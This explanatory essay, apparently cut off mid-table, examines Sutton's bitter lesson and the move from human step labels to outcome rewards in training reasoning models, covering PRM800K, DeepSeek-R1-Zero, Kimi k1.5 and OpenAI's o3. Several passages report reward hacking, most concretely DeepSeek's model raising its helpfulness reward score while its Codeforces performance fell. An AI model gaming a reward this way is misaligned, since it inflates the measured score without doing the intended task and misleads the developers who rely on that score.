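# The bitter lesson and the move from human step labels to outcome rewards in training AI to reason

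## The bitter lesson, step-by-step feedback and the two readings

A large language model starts out as a *base model*, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Base models can solve some mathematics and programming problems, though unreliably, and developers improve them with further training. Much of that training is reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a problem that takes many steps, the reward can depend only on whether the final result is right, or it can depend on the quality of each step.

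Until 2024, many researchers expected step-by-step feedback to work better than feedback on final answers alone, and the best-known experiments paid people to label the steps. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, say earlier work generally assumed that scoring steps was better. In January 2025, two leading reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5, were released. Both had been trained with rewards for final answers and none for individual steps. The approach spread quickly, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant way of training reasoning models.

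There are two common explanations for the success of final-answer rewards. One is that they are a general method that improves with more computation, and that such methods eventually beat built-in human knowledge, a pattern the computer scientist Rich Sutton named the "bitter lesson". The other is that answers in mathematics and code are easy to check, so the result may not carry over to work where they aren't. Both explanations fit what happened in 2025, but they lead to different expectations for medicine, writing, long office tasks and other work without an answer key. Even for mathematics and code, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the conditions under which final-answer rewards suffice as still unclear.

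### Sutton's essay

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a wide margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computing. Researchers on a typical project treat the available computation as fixed, so human knowledge of the problem is one of the few things they can add. But over a period slightly longer than the project, far more computation becomes available.

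He rests the lesson on four historical observations:

1. Researchers have often tried to put their own knowledge into AI systems.
2. Doing so always helps at first, and the researcher enjoys it.
3. Over a longer period the gains level off, and the added knowledge can even get in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

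Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Search means trying many possibilities before choosing one, and learning means adjusting a system from data or experience.

Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Sutton also cites computer vision, where neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

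In the Go passage, Sutton credits not only search but also the use of self-play to learn a *value function*. A value function estimates the expected final reward from a given intermediate point. In Go, it estimates how likely a player is to win from a position in the middle of the game, so it supplies a signal at every move. Nobody labels the moves, because the program learns the estimates from the results of games against itself. In lecture slides at the University of Washington, Luke Zettlemoyer (2026) presents the value function of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, alongside the models that score reasoning steps in language models. Sutton's essay therefore gives no reason to object to step-level signals as such, since he criticizes the use of knowledge that people build in by hand.

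Sutton simplifies the history. Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert outsider to the field, notes that Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, evaluated positions with roughly 8,000 features, many of them drawn from expert analysis. One concerned rooks on a file partly blocked by a pawn, and it proved critical in the second game against Kasparov. Deep Blue also searched about 200 million positions a second at its peak, and Nielsen calls it a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. He guesses that a purely self-taught system would have lost to it badly in 1997. He also objects to the word "ultimately" in Sutton's lesson, because a claim about what ultimately wins, with no date attached, is very hard to refute and offers little guidance on what to build over the next five or ten years.

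### Outcome and process rewards

Suppose the task is to solve 2x + 3 = 7, and a model writes:

1. Subtract 3 from both sides: 2x = 4.
2. Subtract 2 from both sides: x = 4 − 2.
3. So x = 2.

The answer is right, but step 2 is wrong. Subtracting 2 from 2x gives 2x − 2; the correct step is to divide by 2. The mistake doesn't change the answer here because 4 − 2 and 4 ÷ 2 are equal. On 2x + 3 = 9, the same method would give 4 instead of 3.

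A *rollout* is one complete attempt sampled from a model, like the three lines above. An *outcome reward* is a score based only on the final result of an attempt, not on the steps that led to it. The score usually comes from a *checker*, a procedure that decides whether a result is right. For the equation, the checker compares the answer with an answer key. For a program, the checker can be a test suite, and for a formal proof it can be a proof assistant, which is software that verifies every inference. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, is training a model on its own attempts with the reward set by a checker.

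A *process reward*, or step reward, is a score for an intermediate step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the two as formulas. In slightly simpler notation, for a solution with steps $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and final answer $a$:

$$R_{\text{outcome}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the checker accepts } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{process}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

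The algebra solution earns an outcome reward of 1. Its first step earns a process reward of 1 and its second step earns 0. The third step follows validly from the incorrect second step, so its score depends on convention. In the experiments described below, every step from the first serious mistake onward counts as wrong, so the three process rewards are 1, 0 and 0.

With an outcome reward, the training algorithm has to work out which steps of an attempt caused its success or failure, a problem called *credit assignment*. A reward of 1 for the algebra solution makes all three steps more likely, including the bad one. Over thousands of equations, subtracting where one should divide will mostly produce wrong answers, so the habit will lose more reward than it gains. But learning this way is slow and takes many attempts. Process rewards locate the error immediately, but the textbook says they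 are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to exploit. Exploiting a reward means raising the measured score without doing the intended task, and is called *reward hacking*.

Step signals also come in two kinds, which can contradict each other. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) sort step labels into those that estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a step and those that judge whether the step is correct. Step 2 gives x = 4 − 2, and almost any continuation will arrive at 2. A value function, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, would therefore rate that point very highly, although the step is mathematically wrong.

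### What human step labels achieved

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind published the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback in a language task. They used a base model of 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step in the written reasoning. The algebra solution above would count as a trace error but not as a final-answer error.

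One version of the model saw five worked examples in its prompt and otherwise learned from final answers alone. It sampled many solutions, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. Another version learned to imitate full solutions that people had written. When each version sampled 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer, the answer-only model got 23.5% of final answers wrong and the imitator got 22.3% wrong, which is nearly a tie. The answer-only model had needed one to four tokens of human labelling per problem (a token is a word or part of one), while the imitator had needed hundreds.

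The two models differed in their reasoning, with a trace error of 19.8% for the answer-only model and 11.4% for the imitator. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model gave the correct answer, 12, but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day". The size of the gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. If both had to spot a mistake, the error was 7.9% for the answer-only model and 4.6% for the imitator. If one was enough, it was 31.7% and 18.0%.

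Uesato and colleagues also trained models to score solutions. An *outcome reward model* learns to predict whether a solution will turn out right. A *process reward model* scores each step, and they trained theirs on 9,856 human step labels across 1,560 solutions. Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than computing the answer internally. When they trained the answer-only model against this scorer instead of the raw answer check, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, with the scorer picking the final solution in both cases. The best process-based system had a trace error of 3.8%. So in grade-school mathematics, final answers alone could teach a model a good part of what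 it would learn from human step labels. The researchers warned against generalising, because a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer in mathematics but may do so in other domains.

OpenAI took up the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, first circulated in 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) started from the base version of GPT-4 and the MATH dataset of competition-style problems. Labellers marked each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, about eighty times as many labels as DeepMind had collected. The team mainly showed labellers solutions that the current scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that each label on solutions chosen this way was as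 useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

They tested the scorers by *best-of-N* selection. A fixed model writes N solutions to a problem, the scorer ranks them, and only the top-ranked one goes to the answer key. The step scorer's rating of a whole solution is the product of its probabilities that each step is correct. If it gave the three lines of algebra 0.98, 0.10 and 0.95, the solution would score about 0.09 and lose to almost any clean rival. With 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems, the results were:

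| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Process reward model (human step labels) | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model (final answers) | 72.4% |
| Majority vote, no scorer | 69.6% |

The step scorer led at every N, and its lead widened as N grew. It also led on recent school and competition exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and mathematics, with 72.9% against 63.8% for the outcome scorer.

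This was good evidence for human step labels, with two limits. The first is that the outcome scorer's training set was about ten times larger than the step scorer's and had none of the deliberately chosen hard cases. Lightman and colleagues addressed this by training small scorers on identical solutions, with the large step scorer replacing the human labellers, and step labels still gave better results at every dataset size. The second limit matters more for later work, because they deliberately left out reinforcement learning and never used the scorers to train the model that wrote the solutions. The PRM800K results showed that human step labels produce a better scorer of finished solutions, but not that this scorer would also provide a better reward for training. In their survey, Liu and colleagues found that step scorers were better at ranking candidate solutions but generally had no advantage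 over outcome scorers as a reward during reinforcement learning. They attributed this to noisy scores from too little training data.

Even the step scorer's advantage in ranking solutions may be limited to mathematics. Lee and colleagues reproduced it there in 2025, then ran the same kind of comparison on multiple-choice questions from 14 subject areas. The standard step scorer did no better than the standard outcome scorer, and the most reliable of the four types they tried was an outcome scorer that writes out its own verification before giving a verdict. One cause they identify is that a language model, not people, had supplied the step labels outside mathematics, and those labels contained errors. Another is that small errors in step scores compound over a long solution, and scoring that stops at the first mistake penalises solutions in which the mistake is later corrected. Every question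 came with an answer key, though, so the experiment has little bearing on work that is hard to check.

### Who supplies the signal, and how fine it is

Human step labels differ from final-answer rewards in two respects at once, and arguments about the bitter lesson often run them together. One is who supplies the signal, people or computation. The other is how fine the signal is, whether it covers a whole attempt or a single step. The answers can combine in four ways:

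| | One score for the whole attempt | A score for each step |
|---|---|---|
| **People supply it** | Human ratings of complete responses | Human step labels, as in PRM800K |
| **Computation supplies it** | A checker's verdict on the final result, as in RLVR | A value function learned by self-play; success rates of completions sampled from each step |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turned base models into chat assistants, uses human ratings of complete responses. Sampled completions can score a single step without a person reading it. As *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the technique, the model continues many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Because this score measures the step's value rather than its correctness, step 2 of the algebra solution would score high, since nearly every continuation ends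 at x = 2.

The line between human work and computation is less clear than the table suggests, because people also write the answers used to check a model's work. But an answer can be reused far more than a step label. The answer to 2x + 3 = 7 can check every attempt any model makes at that equation, while a label on step 2 applies to one attempt, and as training changes the model, it makes new attempts with new mistakes. A process reward model extends the labels to attempts nobody has labelled, but its scores are predictions, and another model can learn to exploit its errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this criticism, arguing that learned step scorers bring back the openness to gaming that checkers had removed at the level of final answers.

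Between 2023 and 2025 the field's attention moved diagonally across the table, from human labels on steps to automatic verdicts on whole attempts. The source of the feedback and the unit being judged changed together, so readers cannot tell from the move alone which change mattered. Sutton's lesson concerns only the source, which is the difference between the rows. The claim that step-level feedback was a mistake concerns the columns, so it needs support beyond Sutton's lesson and the events of 2025.

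### The two readings as predictions

On the *bitter-lesson reading*, outcome rewards won because they are a general method that improves with computation. Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind argues this briefly in *LLM Reasoning* (2025), a Stanford guest lecture. He reports that training on solutions people wrote generalises poorly and gains little from scale, recommends training on the model's own solutions instead, and quotes Sutton's wish for agents that can discover as people do. This view conflicts with the case for human labels. Lightman and colleagues count it as an advantage of step supervision that it rewards a model for following reasoning that people endorse, but Sutton warns against building our ideas of how we think into AI.

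If this reading is right, hand-designed signals, whether step labels or scoring criteria, should keep losing ground as computation grows, in other fields as well as mathematics. A hand-designed signal whose lead holds or widens as computation increases would count against the reading. An early lead would not, because Sutton's second observation allows for one, and neither would the return of step rewards, provided computation generates them. Stating the test as a trend over a measured range also avoids Nielsen's problem with "ultimately". In 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step* had already reported a widening lead for its scorer trained on human labels as the number of sampled solutions rose. This is weak evidence against the reading, because only the search at test time grew while the model and the labels stayed fixed.

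The *easy-verification reading* holds that outcome rewards won because mathematics and code are easy to check, so the result need not carry over to other tasks. Uesato and colleagues anticipated this reading in 2022, when they proposed that, in general, outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits the rest. The AI researcher Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of tasks that are hard to check. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that even where a checker exists, it usually captures only a narrow notion of quality.

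If this reading is right, outcome rewards should stall where checking is slow, expensive or unreliable, and step signals should return there. The reading would be hard to defend if training on outcomes alone kept improving models at work that is expensive to check, or if step signals came back just as strongly in mathematics and code, where checking costs almost nothing.

The first of these predictions seems more likely to hold than the second. When a model acts over many turns, as in operating a website, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that step scorers for such agents have to estimate this from how the attempt eventually turned out. If so, expensive outcome checks make step scores expensive too, and the step signal has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from people or another model's judgement. Developers may also find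 ways to lower the cost of checking. Wei's essay observes that preparation can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for a competition problem. A laboratory that can pay for step labels can also pay for better checkers, and if the checkers are the better purchase, outcome rewards could spread well beyond mathematics without a return to step signals.

The two readings partly overlap, and Sutton's own writing supports both. *Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001), written eighteen years before *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that a successful AI must be able to tell for itself whether it is working correctly, since otherwise a person has to make that judgement and any corrections. Zhou's lecture cites this essay too, calls a reliable verifier the most crucial part of reinforcement learning, ahead of the choice of algorithm, and lists as the method's drawback that not every task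 can be checked automatically. Chess and Go, the strongest examples in *The Bitter Lesson*, have rules that determine the winner with no extra effort, so they fit the reading that emphasises easy checking as well as they fit Sutton's own.

Mathematics and code have the same ambiguity, so another success for outcome rewards there would do little to show which reading is right. Tasks that are hard to check could show it, if someone measures how each kind of signal performs as computation grows. If step signals designed by people stay ahead on those tasks, that would favour the cheap-checker reading. If signals generated by computation overtake them, that would favour the bitter-lesson reading. If those computed signals are scores for individual steps, the cheap-checker reading would be right about how fine the signal needs to be, and the bitter-lesson reading about where it comes from.

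## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5: training on final answers alone

Two Chinese AI companies announced new models on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1, and Moonshot AI presented Kimi k1.5. Of the three models, R1-Zero comes closest to a pure test of outcome rewards. Developers normally teach a base model to imitate written solutions before starting reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they skipped this stage for R1-Zero because they suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

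### One step of R1-Zero's training

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. Each training step went as follows:

1. The system drew 32 questions and put each into a fixed template. The template describes an assistant that first reasons and then answers, with tags around the two parts. It gives no advice on how to reason.
2. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, 512 in all. An attempt could run to 32,768 tokens, and later in training to 65,536.
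3. A program scored every attempt. The accuracy reward was an outcome reward of 1 or 0, based on answer matching in mathematics and test cases in code. A format reward, with the same weight, went to attempts that kept their reasoning inside the tags.
4. The training algorithm compared each attempt's score with the scores of the other attempts at the same question. It then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

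DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, making about 5.3 million attempts, and nobody had to grade any of them. That is roughly seventy times the number of solutions that people labelled for PRM800K. The questions came from mathematics exams and competitions, programming contests, software bug reports, science tests and logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

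### The group-relative advantage

The comparison in the last step gives the algorithm its name, *group relative policy optimization* or GRPO ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training). For a group of $G$ attempts at one question with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of attempt $i$ is:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

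Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If all eight attempts use the tags, the format reward doesn't change these advantages, because each attempt gets the same extra point and subtracting the mean removes it.

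Every token of an attempt shares the attempt's advantage, including the tokens of any harmless wrong step. The size of the push depends on how often the model succeeds:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training pushes the model strongly towards a rare success and strongly away from a rare failure. But the model learns nothing about the problem from a group with no correct attempt, because all eight rewards equal the mean and all eight advantages are therefore zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) An attempt that went wrong in its last line gets the same reward as one that was nonsense from the start, whereas a process reward could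 score them differently.

This matters most on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no correct one. Outcome rewards therefore work only if the model already succeeds occasionally, which is one reason people dispute whether the ability was in the base model all along. Later developers have mostly responded by choosing questions more carefully. In *Lecture 5* of an online course on training language models, Lambert lists two common practices. One is to sample attempts in advance and keep only questions that the model gets right about 20–80% of the time. The other is to drop groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, and draw new questions to replace them.

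The advantages enter an objective that the algorithm tries to maximise. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. If the advantage is positive, raising $\rho_i$ raises the objective, but clipping removes any benefit from raising it beyond $1+\varepsilon$ in one update. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced the copy with the current model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could still end up far from where it started.

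### What R1-Zero achieved

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. OpenAI's o1, released in full the month before, had scored 79.2% on single attempts. R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest level of the MATH dataset rose from about 55% to 90%. DeepSeek reported that the run took 101,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, not counting the base model.

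The attempts also grew longer, and the model increasingly went back over its own work. Guo and colleagues counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their frequency rose five- to sevenfold. In one attempt at an algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the beginning. Training did not directly reward checking or backtracking, but attempts that included them presumably reached the right answer more often and so had higher advantages.

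At step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and the model's accuracy and the length of its attempts both jumped. The word "wait" was rare early in training and surged after step 8,000, so the sudden change in style that the paper highlights roughly coincides with the new limit. Some of the gain came from letting the model use more computation per attempt, as one would expect from the bitter lesson.

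### Kimi k1.5

*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) used the same basic reward of 1 or 0. Its model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, almost the same as R1-Zero. The team put more work into the checker and the choice of questions, and its report gives a better idea of what this supposedly easy checking involved.

The first difficulty is that the same correct answer can be written in different ways. A solution might give a² − 4 where the answer key has (a + 2)(a − 2). For Kimi k1.5, the Kimi Team used about 800,000 examples to train a model to decide whether a mathematics answer matched the key. In manual spot checks, a version that scored answers immediately was right 84.4% of the time, and one that reasoned first was right 98.5% of the time. The team used the second version. This checker was still a learned model, but its task was much easier than scoring steps because it was given the correct answer.

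Coding problems also needed preparation. Many on the web come without test cases, so the team had a model write programs to generate them, then checked the tests against solutions known to be correct. Of 1,000 contest problems sampled, 323 entered the training set. The team excluded most of the rest either because a simple comparison of outputs couldn't judge them or because it couldn't generate enough reliable tests. Once built, the tests can be reused like an answer key.

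An answer can also be right by luck. The Kimi Team removed multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, then asked a model to guess the answers to the remaining questions without any reasoning. If it guessed correctly within eight tries, the team dropped the question. DeepSeek was less strict and trained on 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, where a model choosing at random among four options would earn the reward a quarter of the time.

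Kimi k1.5 also involved more human design than R1-Zero. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned it on a small set of long solutions, produced by careful prompting and checked for accuracy. They chose solutions that demonstrated planning, evaluating intermediate steps, reflecting and exploring alternatives, habits that R1-Zero picked up during reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning. The two models' scores don't show whether the examples helped, because the base models were different.

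The other addition was a length reward, meant to stop the model from rambling. It compares an attempt's length with the shortest and longest attempts at the same problem, right or wrong. A correct attempt gets a bonus of 0.5 if it is the shortest, a penalty of 0.5 if it is the longest, and something in between otherwise. Wrong attempts get no bonus for being short but are still penalized for being long. The team multiplies this score by a weight and adds it to the main reward. Like the main reward, it applies to a whole attempt, but it rewards brevity. It slowed learning in early tests, so the team turned it on only after an initial phase of training.

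Uesato and colleagues' answer-only model, which nearly tied with imitation in 2022, trained on its successful solutions and discarded the failures. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and k1.5 also learned from failures, so they drew more information from final answers. GRPO gives failures negative advantages, so the model learns to avoid them. K1.5's algorithm has a similar effect. It subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so in the example of two correct attempts out of eight, each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each incorrect one gets −0.25. The Kimi Team compared this with a method that learns only from the best attempts and found that using the failures as well let the model improve with markedly fewer samples.

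### Why neither team scored the steps

DeepSeek tried process reward models and gave them up for three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned scorer invites reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up takes more computation and complicates the system. The Kimi Team's stated objection is to value functions, but it also applies to many step scorers. Suppose a model solving 2x + 3 = 7 subtracts 2 where it should divide, notices the error, corrects it and arrives at x = 2. A signal that judges each step as it comes would penalise the mistake, whereas an outcome reward reinforces the whole sequence, including the recovery that the team wanted the model to learn.

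DeepSeek's other failed attempt fits the bitter lesson less easily. The team tried a method inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, in which the model divides its answer into parts, a tree search explores alternatives, and a value model estimates how promising each partial answer is. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, so the team limited the number of branches, but then the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model guides every step of the search, and the team couldn't train it well enough to keep the system improving. Sutton credits search and a learned value function for the success in Go, and here the step signal came from computation rather than from people. At DeepSeek, outcome rewards therefore beat both human-designed and machine-computed step signals, but only the first result follows from Sutton's lesson.

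A small experiment supports the same conclusion. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO replaced, usually relies on a value model to estimate an advantage for each token. A setting called λ controls how much that estimate depends on the value model's predictions and how much on the actual final reward. DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on MATH problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, a common default, but nearly matched it at λ = 1, where the final reward counts in full for every token.

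This is weak evidence for a general conclusion. Guo and colleagues give no measurements for the process reward model or the tree search, and they caution that their failures don't show either approach is unworkable. But the two teams established that a leading reasoning model could be built without either method.

### The bitter-lesson reading in early 2025

DeepSeek presented R1-Zero in terms close to Sutton's. Guo and colleagues argue that relying on human reasoning examples limits scale, introduces human biases and keeps a model from reasoning better than its examples. Instead of teaching the model how to solve problems, they write, "we simply provide it with the right incentives". Some commentators summed up the recipe as guess and check, the simplest explanation they had considered for how o1 worked. The essay *o1 a technical primer* calls o1 a new frontier of the bitter lesson. According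 to the essay, OpenAI had found the simplest possible way to add search to a language model, by training it with reinforcement learning until it searched within its own written reasoning.

The Kimi Team explains this idea by comparison with tree search, which keeps a record of partial solutions and of judgements about which are promising. A model can write all of this as text, so if it writes long enough, it can try an approach, judge it, abandon it and try another within a single attempt. The length of the attempt then serves as the search budget. In the team's experiments, accuracy rose with length, and a smaller model could match a larger one by reasoning for longer. This partly resolves the difficulty about DeepSeek's tree search. Search did help, but it worked better when the model learned to do it than when engineers built it around the model.

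Scale also mattered. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, because longer answers only led to repetition. Models of 32 billion parameters and above did improve. Lambert reports that this kind of training seems to have become practical only with base models from about 2024 onwards. If so, researchers who preferred step labels in 2022 or 2023 weren't necessarily wrong about the models they had. Even at 32 billion parameters, imitation worked better than reinforcement learning. A model of that size scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of its own reinforcement learning, while one trained to imitate solutions from R1's training scored 72.6%. That imitation depended on a larger model having first learned by reinforcement.

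DeepSeek's conclusion supports both readings. Guo and colleagues write that the key to unlocking a base model's potential is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation, rather than large-scale human annotation. Replacing annotation with computation fits Sutton's lesson, while the need for a reliable verifier supports the reading that the gains depend on answers being easy to check. They predict that machines will surpass people at any task a verifier can evaluate effectively, however complex, but say that scaling up the method remains an open challenge for tasks such as writing, where no reliable reward exists.

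The R1 results contain a small test of the second reading. DeepSeek-V3 is the company's ordinary chat model, built on the same base model as R1. Between V3 and R1, accuracy on AIME rose from 39.2% to 79.8%, and the rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 1134 to 2029. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, accuracy rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. Software fixes can be checked by running the project's tests, but the tests take a long time, and DeepSeek says this is why it had not used reinforcement learning extensively on such tasks. The gain was therefore small where checking was slow, as the second reading predicts. To deal with the delay, DeepSeek planned to run the tests in parallel with the rest of the training, and did not propose scoring steps.

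### What people added to the full R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, and again relied on human judgement at several points. The team collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model used these as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek calls these the *cold-start* examples and says it made them mainly to improve the product. It then fine-tuned the base model on them, ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples of all kinds, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning.

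| Test | R1-Zero | Cold-start examples only | After first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Codeforces (programming rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, judged by a model) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |

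R1 scored more than nine points lower than R1-Zero on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad, but slightly higher on AIME and much higher in programming contests. If human input merely got in the way, R1 should have been worse on all three. The comparison isn't clean, because R1-Zero used about two and a half times as much computation and had a higher limit on the length of its attempts. R1's gains in following instructions and in general helpfulness, which no answer key had covered, are much clearer.

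During R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the intended language. When DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion parameters without this reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding the reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

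For open-ended requests, the last round of training used two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, picked the better response in each pair, following written instructions to value helpfulness, relevance and concision. Most of the helpfulness signal therefore came from computation, and each response got a single score. Judged by the bitter lesson alone, that signal should have been a good candidate for scaling up.

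The model in training learned to exploit the preference rewards. In one run, its helpfulness score kept rising while its performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training. R1-Zero had trained for 10,400 steps on rewards from fixed rules.

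## OpenAI's o3 and the measured returns to compute

In February 2025, a few weeks after the release of R1, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* compared two of the company's own reasoning systems. For the older one, o1-ioi, engineers had designed an elaborate procedure for searching through candidate solutions to contest problems. The newer one, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and scored much higher without such a procedure. The comparison bears on Sutton's lesson because OpenAI removed a search that humans had designed, but it doesn't address whether to score individual steps, since step labels played no part in it.

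### From a designed search to a learned one

OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Contestants had ten hours for six problems and could submit up to 50 programs per problem. Each problem has several subtasks worth separate points, and a contestant keeps the best score on each. OpenAI gave its o1 model extra reinforcement learning on programming, then added this procedure:

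1. Split each problem into its subtasks and sample 10,000 programs for each.
2. Have the model write code that generates random test inputs, and more code that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules. Keep 256 inputs that pass at least 75% of these checks.
3. Run every program on the 256 inputs and group those with identical outputs into clusters.
4. Rank the clusters, using a learned scoring function, errors on the generated inputs and failures on the contest's public examples. Lower a cluster's rank each time one of its programs is submitted.
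5. Submit the best program from the best cluster for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest. Once a subtask is solved, discard programs for its harder versions that disagree with the solution.

OpenAI tuned the penalties in the ranking on problems from earlier olympiads. o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty submissions chosen at random would have averaged 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection procedure, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. So the model had written programs good enough for gold, but the procedure failed to select them.

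With o3, OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem from the original problem statement and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. This simple rule was enough for a gold-level score. OpenAI also simulated contests on Codeforces:

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi without its selection procedure | 1807 | 156 |
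| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public examples | 2092 | – |
| o1-ioi with the full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

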